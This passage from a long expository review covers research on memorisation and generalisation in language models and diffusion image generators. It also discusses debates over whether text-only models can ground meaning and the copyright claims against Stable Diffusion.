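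If this is right, the grammar of Wang and colleagues was simple enough for even their largest model to learn it before memorising much. Ordinary text contains easy regularities, hard ones and passages that occur many times, so memorising and generalising need not happen in a single order. *Don't Forget!* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. It compared passages that the finished model could recite with similar ones it could not. In the version with a billion weights, the two groups separated within the first 1% of training. After 10,000 steps, the model predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would later recite, almost twice the share for the others. Its score on a basic grammar test first levelled off at about the same time. Because the researchers chose passages that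 the model eventually memorised, the result shows when memorisation happens but not how common it is.

Image generators seem to follow the order that Wang and colleagues found. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) report that the models produce good new pictures early in training and memorise only later.

### Learning as lossy compression

A language model has to discard most of its training text. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes this as lossy compression. JPEG compression is also lossy. It can shrink a photograph from 25 megabytes to 3 by dropping subtle variations of colour that people hardly notice, whereas a zip file is lossless and restores every byte when unpacked.

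Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest possible size of a lossy copy. The rate is the number of bits kept, and the distortion is the amount of error allowed. For a series of fair coin flips, of which the copy may get a share *D* wrong (up to half),

rate per flip = 1 + *D* log₂ *D* + (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*)

A perfect copy takes 1 bit per flip. If 11% of the flips may be wrong, half a bit is enough.

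In that example all errors count equally. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and others proposed in 2000, counts only the loss of information that helps to predict something. Let *X* be the input, *Y* what the system has to predict and *Z* its representation of the input. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) is the number of bits by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *X*. The best representation makes

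*I*(*X*;*Z*) − *β* *I*(*Y*;*Z*)

as small as possible, where *β* sets the value of a bit that helps the prediction. In the language of Wang and colleagues, identifying a token takes log₂ 60 = 5.91 bits. But the grammar allows the same continuations after all ten tokens in category A, so it is enough to represent the category, which takes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Only a model that memorises particular sentences has a use for the rest.

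In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted that networks would first gain information about the answer and then shed irrelevant information about the input. The results of an experiment with handwritten digits matched this prediction. Later work found that the shedding could depend on the type of unit in the network, and that networks could generalise without it.

Conklin and colleagues looked for these phases in OLMo2, a family of open language models with copies saved during training. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through the copies and estimated how much information the activations contained about the current token and the next one. In the models with 7 and 32 billion weights, information about the next token rose first. Once the training error began to level off, the activations lost information about the current token but kept most of their information about the next. The model with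 1 billion weights completed the first phase but did not compress in the second.

The researchers also computed the ratio *I*(*Y*;*Z*)/*I*(*X*;*Z*) for 47 finished models. It is close to 1 when nearly everything the activations keep is useful for prediction. Models with a higher ratio tended to have better average scores across six benchmarks (rank correlation 0.52). On its own, the information about the next token had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08). The scores correlated more strongly (0.76) with how much information the activations held about which of two answers people preferred.

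These are correlations, and better training data could improve both the compression and the scores. The estimates also depend on the sample of text and use at most four tokens of context. They measure what a model's activations retain of the text it is reading, whereas Morris and colleagues measured what the weights retain of the training data. The results are therefore better evidence that models represent text compactly than that a model is a compressed copy of the internet, a description that has since mattered in copyright disputes.

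In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay that accompanies the paper, Conklin extends the idea to people. Conklin remembers a few moments exactly, such as standing in the school's orchestra room on hearing about a university place, but keeps only the general "shape" of most friendships. Dropping details puts similar things close together, so what someone learned about one carries over to the others. Conklin connects this with a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in the 1950s. Under this law, the probability that people treat two things as equivalent falls exponentially with the distance between them in a mental space. For example, if it is 37% at a distance of 1, it is 14% at a distance of 2.

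The comparison fits a pupil who remembers that Paris is the capital of France but forgets the classroom where they learned it. But Conklin and colleagues ran no tests on people, and any learner with limited storage has to discard something. Compression alone therefore makes models and people alike at Marr's computational level, but they may still differ in what they discard. In the experiment with "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness", for example, people seem to have discarded the word frequencies that GPT-J kept.

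## Whether text alone can give a model concepts, from 2020

A model that compresses text well has to pick up the regularities of language, but words also refer to things in the world. Someone who knows the word "coconut", for example, can usually find one on a beach. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn this connection between words and things, called grounding, however much text it is trained on.

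### From a Chinese dictionary to an octopus

The problem is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown signs. Codebreakers do decipher ancient languages in a similar way, but they already know another language and a good deal about the world.

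Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He thought that only some words need to be grounded directly in the things they name, and that others can be grounded through those words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then identify a zebra the first time they see one. Harnad expected neural networks to provide the direct grounding by learning which features of an image go with which name, but a network trained only on text has no images to learn from.

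Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. (NLU is natural language understanding.) By "form" they mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use the expression to get across. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*. The argument then runs:

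1. The meaning of an expression connects it to something outside language.
2. Training on text alone supplies only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn how two sets of things pair up by looking at one of the sets.
4. So a model trained only on text does not learn meaning.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has no useful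 answer.

Bender and Koller stress that A supplies the meaning of these replies herself, because people who write English normally mean something by it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this tendency linguistic pareidolia, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They add that the tendency doesn't make every such attribution wrong.

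In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and others gave the sceptical view its best-known label in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) respond to this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They describe a stochastic parrot as a model that has learned only to predict sequences, has no access to the intentions of the people who wrote its training text, and intends nothing by its own output.

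In the octopus story, Bender and Koller make a claim about meaning and also predict that a system trained on form will be found out sooner or later. The prediction has not held up well. GPT-2 answered their bear question with "You're not going to get away with this!", but by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They therefore retell the story with an octopus whose deception the castaways might never notice. The claim that its messages have no meaning of their own then depends entirely on the argument's premises.

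The argument also covers fewer systems than it did in 2020. Bender and Koller limited it to models trained only to predict text, and accepted that a learner might get some meaning from pictures paired with text, or from code with tests that show what a program should output. Developers now also train most chatbots on images, people's ratings of answers and whether a program worked. The argument still applies to what the models learn from text, which makes up most of their training.

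### Concepts as relations to other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject the premise that meaning needs a link to something outside language. People understand "justice", which picks out no object, and "aphid-sized accordion", though none exist. Even for "postage stamp", actual stamps don't seem to settle the meaning. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or be scents that intelligent ants put on their letters. Nobody considered all these cases when learning the word, but people can accept them because a stamp is, roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

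On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its content mainly from its relations to other concepts. A model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movement of the Moon. They say the octopus lacks part of the concept "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, just as people who had never heard of hydrogen lacked part of the concept "water". They answer the charge that language models are parrots by arguing that a model's words express structured internal states, so the words have whatever conceptual roles those states have.

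Piantadosi and Hill rely heavily on evidence that similar words have similar representations in models and in people. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theorists have traditionally required more, including sensitivity to which thoughts follow from which. For example, someone who thinks "it is cold and wet" should be ready to conclude that it is wet. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that conceptual role theory suits logical words best, since they refer to nothing, but still maintains that a language model's "and" has no meaning.

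Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a different difficulty. A great many networks of concepts could be consistent within themselves, so something has to make one of them fit our world. Colours show the problem on a small scale. Suppose a learner knows only that orange lies halfway between red and yellow:

red – orange – yellow

If red, orange and yellow lie in a row, with orange at a distance of 1 from each of the others, the distance from red to yellow is 2. Reversing the row leaves every distance the same, so a learner cannot work out from these distances which end is red. One labelled sample of red would be enough to identify it.

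Language models seem to be in a similar position, with a much richer set of relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and others, which found that models' representations of colour words are arranged much like the colours themselves in CIELAB, a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look to people. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, the amounts of red, green and blue light (255, 0, 0 for red), and it then did well at producing codes for other names. It may have remembered some of them, since many web pages list such codes. But it also learned words for directions in small grid worlds made of text characters, even when the researchers had rotated the worlds, which would be harder to do from memory. Text had apparently taught GPT-3 much of the structure, and a few examples connected it to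 the codes. The codes are only numbers, however, so a sceptic can reply that GPT-3 has still never perceived a colour.

### What people born blind know about colour

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born blind or partially sighted represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. A person born blind cannot pick out the red ball from three by looking, which is the kind of test the octopus fails, but few would conclude that the word "red" means nothing when that person uses it. Being able to pick out a thing is therefore too strict a condition for having a concept of it.

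Sceptics have a good answer in Harnad's terms. Someone born blind knows tomatoes by touch and taste, so "the colour of ripe tomatoes" can inherit some grounding, as "zebra" does. Xu and colleagues also note that blind people can draw on touch and on sensations from inside the body. A model trained only on text has no grounded words to start from. Blind people also learn language in conversation with people who share their surroundings, which Bender and Koller think matters a great deal. They cite a report of Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German, and an experiment in which babies learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds when they heard them from a person in the room but not from a screen. The colour studies show that people can learn about colour without sight, but not that a learner could do so without any senses or shared situations.

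### How a model's states could be about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad and many others have looked for the missing link in the wrong place. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

- referential: a representation is connected to the thing itself;
- sensorimotor: a word is connected to sights, sounds and movements;
- relational: a word is connected to other words;
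- communicative: two speakers settle on the same interpretation;
- epistemic: a word is connected to facts in a store of knowledge.

They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people ever sense and do. A network trained to predict what comes next in the recordings would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Yet it would have had no more direct contact with footballs than a language model has, because both learn from records of other people's dealings with the world. They grant that such recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

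According to the theories they draw on, a state refers to something because of a combination of cause and history. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke doesn't represent fire until some system uses it as a sign. The system must also be able to get things wrong. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and natural selection kept them because they do, so detecting edges is their function. If a cell fires when there is no edge, that is an error.

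Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet these conditions, especially those fine-tuned on human feedback. The people who wrote the training text had dealt with the things they wrote about, so there is a causal chain from coconuts to the model's representation of "coconut". Feedback can then give the representation a function. If raters prefer true answers, training strengthens states that help the model represent the world accurately. This step is the weakest part of the case, because raters can also prefer answers that merely please them, and training would then strengthen the states that produce those answers.

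*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shorter argument, by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, based on the idea that reference comes from belonging to a community. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they use a name whose history leads back to him, and a model trained on a community's texts may inherit the reference in the same way. Both arguments would show at most that a model's words are about the right things, not that the model thinks about those things as people do.

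### Rating thousands of words

Experiments can partly answer whether grounding changes how a learner represents concepts. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing models with grounding to models without it. If researchers can measure no difference between the models' representations, there is little reason to think grounding matters for them.

Xu and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 English words. They used published ratings from two large groups of people and gave the same instructions to two models trained on text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. The table counts the cases in which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed less with individual people than people agree with one another. Each model counts once for each question.

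| Kind of question | Example for "flower" | Cases on a par with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensorimotor questions | How exciting is it? | 16 of 28 |
| Six sensory questions | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Five motor questions | How much do you experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six cases in the last two rows. The models trained on images also came closer to people on questions about vision, such as how easily a word calls up a mental picture. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, take this as evidence that language alone gives an impoverished account of concepts tied to the body. But they also ask how much sensory information language contains, since text-only models can recover which adjectives people associate with which colours.

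Results from newer models suggest that it contains a lot. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (May 2026) asked 21 models how strongly they related 751 nouns to each of 14 things, such as colour, taste, emotion and time. The table shows how well some of the models' ratings correlated with human ratings. The sensory column averages five questions, and the last column covers a single question about self-motion.

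| Model | Takes images | Sensory | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, did far better on the sensory questions than Qwen3-VL 8B, a model of the same size that takes images. Training on images is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for rating sensory qualities as people do. Larger models generally did better on these questions, so part of the gap that Xu and colleagues found was probably due to the limits of the models available at the time. Models are still weak on movement, though only one question here tests it. Models may also have seen some of the published human ratings during training, which would make them appear to know more about the senses than they do. *Contextualized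 sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning on some human ratings of this kind clearly improved models' ratings.

### What comes to mind for "justice"

Chlapanis and colleagues ran the rating task to help explain the results of two other experiments, which tested what models mention when they aren't asked about a particular quality. In the first, they gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each, using the instructions from an earlier study of people. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor content, inner states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. They then measured whether, for example, the words that drew many emotional answers from people also drew many from the model being tested.

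The models' average correlation with people over the four categories was at most 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with 236 abstract words, the highest was 0.36, against 0.91 between groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. But on the rating task, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.76. The study's main text gives the human ceiling for ratings as 0.89, but the calculation in its appendix gives 0.78, which would put the best models about at the ceiling.

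Some features of the experiment make the low figure look worse than it is. The figure compares the proportions of answers in broad categories, so it doesn't mean that the models gave bizarre answers. The human figures compare group averages, and any single person would agree with the group less. The people in the first experiment also worked in German, whereas the models were given English translations. None of this seems likely to explain a gap of this size. When people checked the automatic sorting for three of the models, the correlations barely changed.

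The split between the two tasks suggests that models have information they don't use as people do, much as a student who knows funerals are sad may still write "burial" and "ceremony" when asked what comes to mind. The researchers found some support for this inside two small Gemma models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split another network's activations into many separate features. The strength of some features followed human ratings, including ratings of sensory qualities that the smaller model rated badly. However, the researchers reported the best match among many candidate features, which makes high correlations more likely. Amplifying a feature tied to social content raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points.

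What the gap implies about models' concepts depends on what a concept is. If it is a body of knowledge, the ratings suggest that large models have much of the knowledge that people have. If it is a role in thinking, as Piantadosi and Hill hold, then it includes what a thinker brings up unprompted, and the models' concept of justice differs from ours. The gap is also largest for abstract words, where Piantadosi and Hill expected contact with objects to matter least. The models' correlations with people were higher on concrete nouns, between 0.29 and 0.53. People seem to associate abstract words with feelings and remembered situations, which text describes but a model has not experienced.

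Alternatively, fine-tuning may have taught assistants to answer like a dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, did best on the free task, ahead of larger and more recent models. Testing the same models before and after fine-tuning would help show whether the gap comes from their concepts or from their style of answering.

### One kind of understanding or several

In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites the survey and a 2023 review of the debate by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who thought there might be distinct modes of understanding, each with its own strengths and limits. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside the question of understanding, though they think that having states about the world may be a step towards it but is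 probably not enough.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), show why people who agree on every fact can disagree about the word. One system predicts how far an object falls by looking up stored measurements for 1 second, 2 seconds and so on. Another calculates

*d* = ½*gt*²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. On a certain test the table is right 83% of the time and the formula 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in performance may prefer the table. Someone who thinks that it consists in the right internal model will prefer the formula, which captures how distance depends on time. A new question can bring the two closer. Asked about 1.5 seconds, the formula gives about 11 metres and the table has no entry.

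Chen and colleagues add two further conditions that people sometimes place on understanding. The first is shared history. An AI therapist that has talked to Alex for months may seem to understand Alex but not a stranger who happens to be just like Alex, although it would serve both equally well. The second is experience, as when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't yet know what love is.

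Much of the dispute over text-only models is about these conditions. Piantadosi and Hill look for understanding in the relations among internal states, and the work on colour words supports them. Harnad, and Bender and Koller, require a history of contact with things or with speakers' intentions, which better performance cannot supply by itself. Like these models, a person born blind has never seen red, but that person does have the history of contact. A theory that requires both the history and the experience therefore has to deny that someone born blind fully understands "red".

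Chen and colleagues think the right notion depends on the purpose. For a tool, performance may be all that matters. Researchers who use a model to study the human mind need to know whether it represents things as people do, and someone who confides in a chatbot may care whether it has ever felt anything.

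## How image generators make new pictures, from 2022

The London company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The following January, three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI and two other companies with similar tools. In their complaint, an exhibit in Justia's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023), they called Stable Diffusion "merely a complex collage tool". They claimed that the model holds a compressed copy of every picture it trained on and blends these copies into pictures that only seem new. In their view, "learning" was a metaphor for a process that little resembled human learning.

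The artists argued that nothing except copies of the training pictures could go into a generated picture, though they expected a blend of many pictures to look like none of them. As an example, they gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream". All the dogs seemed to have caps, but only one seemed to be eating ice cream. The artists blamed a lack of training pictures that combine all three things, and wrote that a human artist could easily draw the scene. Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* reports that in July 2023 the judge was inclined to dismiss almost all of this first complaint but to let the artists revise it. Researchers could test whether such a model holds copies and whether it makes new pictures by combining them.

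### Training pictures that come back

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, looked for copied objects by giving Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions from its training data and comparing each result with 12 million training pictures. About 170 results (1.88%) exceeded a similarity threshold above which they saw a good deal of copying. Often only part of a picture was copied, such as the background. Prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time. The search probably missed copies, because the 12 million pictures were less than 0.6% of the training data. But captions from the training data may trigger copying more often than other prompts do.

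Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, counted only near-identical copies of whole pictures. They took the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption, or 175 million images. When at least 10 of the 500 were almost the same, they compared them with the training data. They recovered 94 training pictures, or 109 when they also judged copies by eye. The first figure is about one for every 3,700 captions, even though they had chosen the captions most likely to succeed. From Imagen, a Google model with more than twice as many weights, they recovered 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated pictures and 3 of 500 unusual pictures that appeared only once in its training data. They recovered none of 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion.

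Copying is far more common when the training set is small. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models, each on half of the CIFAR10 images, and found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the dataset, among about a million outputs. A model that Somepalli and colleagues trained on 300 celebrity faces produced mostly copies. With 3,000 faces copies were infrequent, and with the full set of 30,000 the new faces resembled training faces without being identical. Repeating images in the training set also encourages copying, but only if some are repeated more than others. Somepalli and colleagues point out that if every picture appeared 1,000 times, the same number of training steps should produce the same model as if each appeared once.

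These results support the artists' claim for some pictures, but Stable Diffusion is too small to hold a usable copy of every picture it was trained on. It has 890 million weights, and Nasr and colleagues put its training set at 160 million pictures. If each weight had 32 bits and stored nothing but pictures, there would be 22 bytes per picture, enough for 22 letters of text. Somepalli and colleagues count more than 2 billion pictures in the first round of training, which would leave less than two bytes each.

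### Why a perfect model would only copy

The rarity of copies is surprising, because a diffusion model that fully reached its training goal would produce nothing else. Real systems also shrink the picture as they add noise, but the argument is simpler without that, so let the noisy version of a training picture *y* be

*z* = *y* + *σn*

where *n* is random noise and *σ* is the noise level. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating *y*. Many training pictures could have led to the same *z*. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is therefore an average of all the training pictures, each counted according to the probability *p*ᵢ that it was the source:

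estimate = Σ *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, with *p*ᵢ proportional to e^(−|*z* − *y*ᵢ|²/2*σ*²)

Here |*z* − *y*ᵢ| is the distance between the noisy picture and training picture *i*, and the probabilities add up to 1. Generation follows a quantity called the score, which points in the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable:

score = (estimate − *z*)/*σ*² = Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *z*)/*σ*²

So every training picture pulls on the noisy one. In the simplest case, a picture has one pixel and the training data contain only a black picture (−1) and a white one (+1). Suppose the pixel has reached *z* = 0.5 during generation. At noise level *σ* = 5, the chance that it came from the white picture is 51%, so white's pull is 0.51 × (1 − 0.5)/25 = 0.010. The table gives the pulls of black and white at this noise level and at a much lower one.

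| Noise level | Source was black | Source was white | Pull towards black | Pull towards white | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *σ* = 5 | 49% | 51% | −0.029 | +0.010 | −0.019 |
| *σ* = 0.5 | 2% | 98% | −0.11 | +1.96 | +1.86 |

At the high noise level, black and white are almost equally likely sources. Black pulls harder because it is further away, so the pixel moves towards 0, the grey halfway between them. At the low noise level, white is much more likely. As the pixel gets closer to white, white becomes even more likely and pulls more strongly, so the pixel ends at exactly +1. If it had drifted below 0, it would have ended at −1. Grey is the best estimate when there is a lot of noise, but the finished pixel is always black or white.

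The same happens with millions of photographs. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) show that the ideal estimate moves from the average of all the training pictures at high noise to the single nearest one at low noise. The artists wrote that a diffusion model's main goal is to reconstruct its training pictures as accurately as possible, which fairly describes the ideal solution. But any originality must then come from a network's failure to reach that solution, as Kamb and Ganguli (2025) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Image generators differ in this way from classifiers such as Inception, which got every training image right and still did well on new ones.

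### A mosaic of patches

Most departures from the ideal solution would presumably produce a blur, so a theory has to explain why the results are sensible pictures. Kamb and Ganguli explained this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. In these networks, the estimate for a pixel depends only on the pixels around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, except near the edges (translation symmetry).

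They then worked out the best score that a network with these two limits could reach. The formula is almost the same as before, but each pixel now has its own set of probabilities, which depend on how well the patch around it matches patches from the training pictures. With translation symmetry alone, a model could only return training pictures shifted sideways or up and down. With locality alone, it could combine patches from different pictures, but only in their original positions. With both, it can place patches from different pictures anywhere, producing a mosaic in which each pixel matches the centre of the training patch most similar to its surroundings.

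If the training set contains only one all-black and one all-white picture, the ideal model can return only those two. A model that uses patches of 3 × 3 pixels instead produces black-and-white patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. It can produce stripes two pixels wide, because six of the nine pixels in each patch then have the centre pixel's colour, but it can't produce a lone white pixel on black. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

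To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The only thing they had to measure from the networks was the patch size, which starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels near the end. They measured the fit by *r*², the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula predicts. The median was about 0.95 for the best match on each of four sets of small images (digits, clothes, celebrity faces and CIFAR10), and separate results for each network and dataset ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. The formula also reproduced mistakes, such as the three-legged trousers that networks trained on clothes sometimes drew. When the late steps cover only a few pixels at a time, they can finish a leg without any information about how many others there are.

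Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another and so breaks the formula's assumption of locality. On a CIFAR10 model with attention, the formula's median *r*² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal solution that returns only training pictures. Some of the model's pictures were as incoherent as the mosaics, and some were coherent but looked little like them. In the largest group, the model's picture resembled the mosaic but contained a recognisable object, often against a smoother background. Attention therefore seems to coordinate distant parts of the picture so that they form an object, but Kamb and Ganguli do not have a formula for how it does this.

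For these small networks, it is partly right to call a mosaic of training patches a collage. But the formula calculates directly from the training pictures, while a finished network has only its weights. A close match between their outputs is evidence that the network has learned nearly the same calculation, but not that it has stored the patches.

The theory also leaves out prompts. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on computer-made scenes with one to three objects, using the objects' positions as the prompt, and then prompted them for more objects. One model could place up to seven. Two others, which differed only in how they received the positions, could place up to two and three. In the successful model, each part of the picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and the prompted positions near it. When Bradley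 built this locality into the model that had placed only two objects, it could place nine.

Words such as "watercolour" affect every pixel, so text prompts need a different kind of separation. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, Bradley found little sign that each pixel depended on only part of the prompt, but found this pattern among the network's internal features. That would let a model combine a style with a subject even if no training picture had both. Bradley's models suggest that some image generators can go beyond their training images, which the artists argued was impossible, and that whether they do depends on details of their design.

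### Training time and network design

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, group the explanations for why diffusion models rarely copy their training images into three kinds. Kamb and Ganguli's explanation is based on the network's design. Others hold that the network has too few weights to memorise its data, or that training ends before it does so.

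Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, tested the last of these with models of about half a billion weights, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR10 images. The models were large enough to memorise the images, and by the end of training the share of their pictures that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for smaller ones. But the number of training steps before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of images. Favero and colleagues found the same pattern in a text diffusion model. Bonnaire and colleagues found it too, and reported that the time needed to produce good pictures hardly depends on the size of the dataset. A larger dataset therefore lengthens the period of training in which a model produces good pictures without copying.

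Favero and colleagues also trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 celebrity faces each and had both generate faces from the same noise. The models produced nearly identical faces until they began copying their training pictures. After that, each model's faces became more like those in its own training set. The early similarity is hard to reconcile with the collage claim, because blends of different stored pictures should look different. It fits the patch theory better, since small patches from two large sets of faces are probably much alike.

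Marion and Wu think these results largely settle why large models do not memorise their data, because copying would start only after far more training than models get in practice. They see what a model learns before that point as the open question. They separate novelty, the absence of copies, from fidelity, how closely the pictures resemble real ones as a group. In their experiments on CIFAR10, the usual measures of fidelity gave nearly the same result against training images as against unseen ones, even after the model had begun to copy, so a good score on these measures is no evidence that the pictures are new. Fidelity also improved, worsened, then improved again during training. They could not explain this pattern and did not see it on the larger ImageNet set.

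Memorisation can also affect a model that makes no exact copies. Kaiser and Kollmann examined models' estimates of the finished picture partway through generation. With longer training and larger models, these estimates came to resemble training pictures more than unseen pictures of the same kind. Their similarity to the unseen pictures did not fall, so the models had not simply stopped generalising.

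Levine and Weiss returned to network design in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (May 2026). They trained five versions of one network on the same 1,000 celebrity faces, then generated images from each using the same starting noise. Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network, so adding one makes each pixel depend on a wider area.

| Version of the network | Pictures it produced |
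|---|---|
| Standard, three pooling layers | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (less capacity) | Blurred faces |
| Opposite edges of the image joined | Faces that ignore position in the frame |

Locality could explain the first three rows, since networks that cover too wide an area produce copies and networks that cover too narrow an area produce distortions. It does not explain the last two, because those networks cover the same area as the standard one but produce quite different pictures. The statistics of the training data cannot explain the differences either, because all five versions had the same data. Levine and Weiss conclude that diffusion models succeed only when the limits of the network happen to suit the pictures. But they used only 1,000 pictures, and according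 to the law that Favero and colleagues found, copying should begin early with so small a set. With hundreds of millions of pictures, the version with four pooling layers might never start copying.

### Blends in an associative memory

Pham's doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), uses the energy that Hopfield defined for his network. Probable pictures have low energy, the score points downhill, and the model generates a picture by descending to a low point. With few training pictures, each one lies at the bottom of its own valley, and the model can only reproduce them. As the training set grows, these valleys shrink and new low points appear that match no training picture. Some blend stored pictures, like the majority patterns in an overloaded Hopfield network. With still more data, the low points join into a continuous floor where the model can find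 any number of new pictures.

In a toy version, Pham trained a model on points from a circle. With two training points, the model reproduced those two. With nine, it also produced points that weren't in the training set, and with 1,000, the whole circle had low energy. Pham then trained models on four sets of images and generated four times as many pictures as each training set contained. Pham classed a generated picture as memorised if it closely matched a training picture, spurious if it matched only other generated pictures, and generalised if it matched neither. On all four sets, the share of spurious pictures rose and then fell as memorised pictures gave way to generalised ones. Larger networks needed more training data to move from memorising to generalising.

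Researchers have usually treated spurious states as a defect of memory, but Pham argues that creativity begins with them. The thesis shows that they appear at the right moment, but they are never more than a small share of the pictures. Most new pictures come from the continuous floor, and the theory does not explain why that floor should consist of plausible churches or faces, which Marion and Wu consider an open question.

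Memorised pictures behave like deep valleys in large models. Sharma and Martiniani (2026) found in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* that many of the most stable images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are training pictures, such as stock photographs.

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that memorised and new pictures also differ in the activations they produce. A small network trained on five faces stored the faces themselves in its weights, while one trained on 10,000 stored general patterns of variation among them. In larger models, including Stable Diffusion, a memorised picture strongly activates a few units, and a new one activates many units more evenly. This resembles Hinton and colleagues' distinction between local and distributed representations. One model can contain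 both kinds, because it memorises where its training data are sparse and generalises where they are plentiful. New pictures were also much easier to edit by changing the activations, as expected if their representations carry general qualities that can vary separately.

### Remembering and imagining in people

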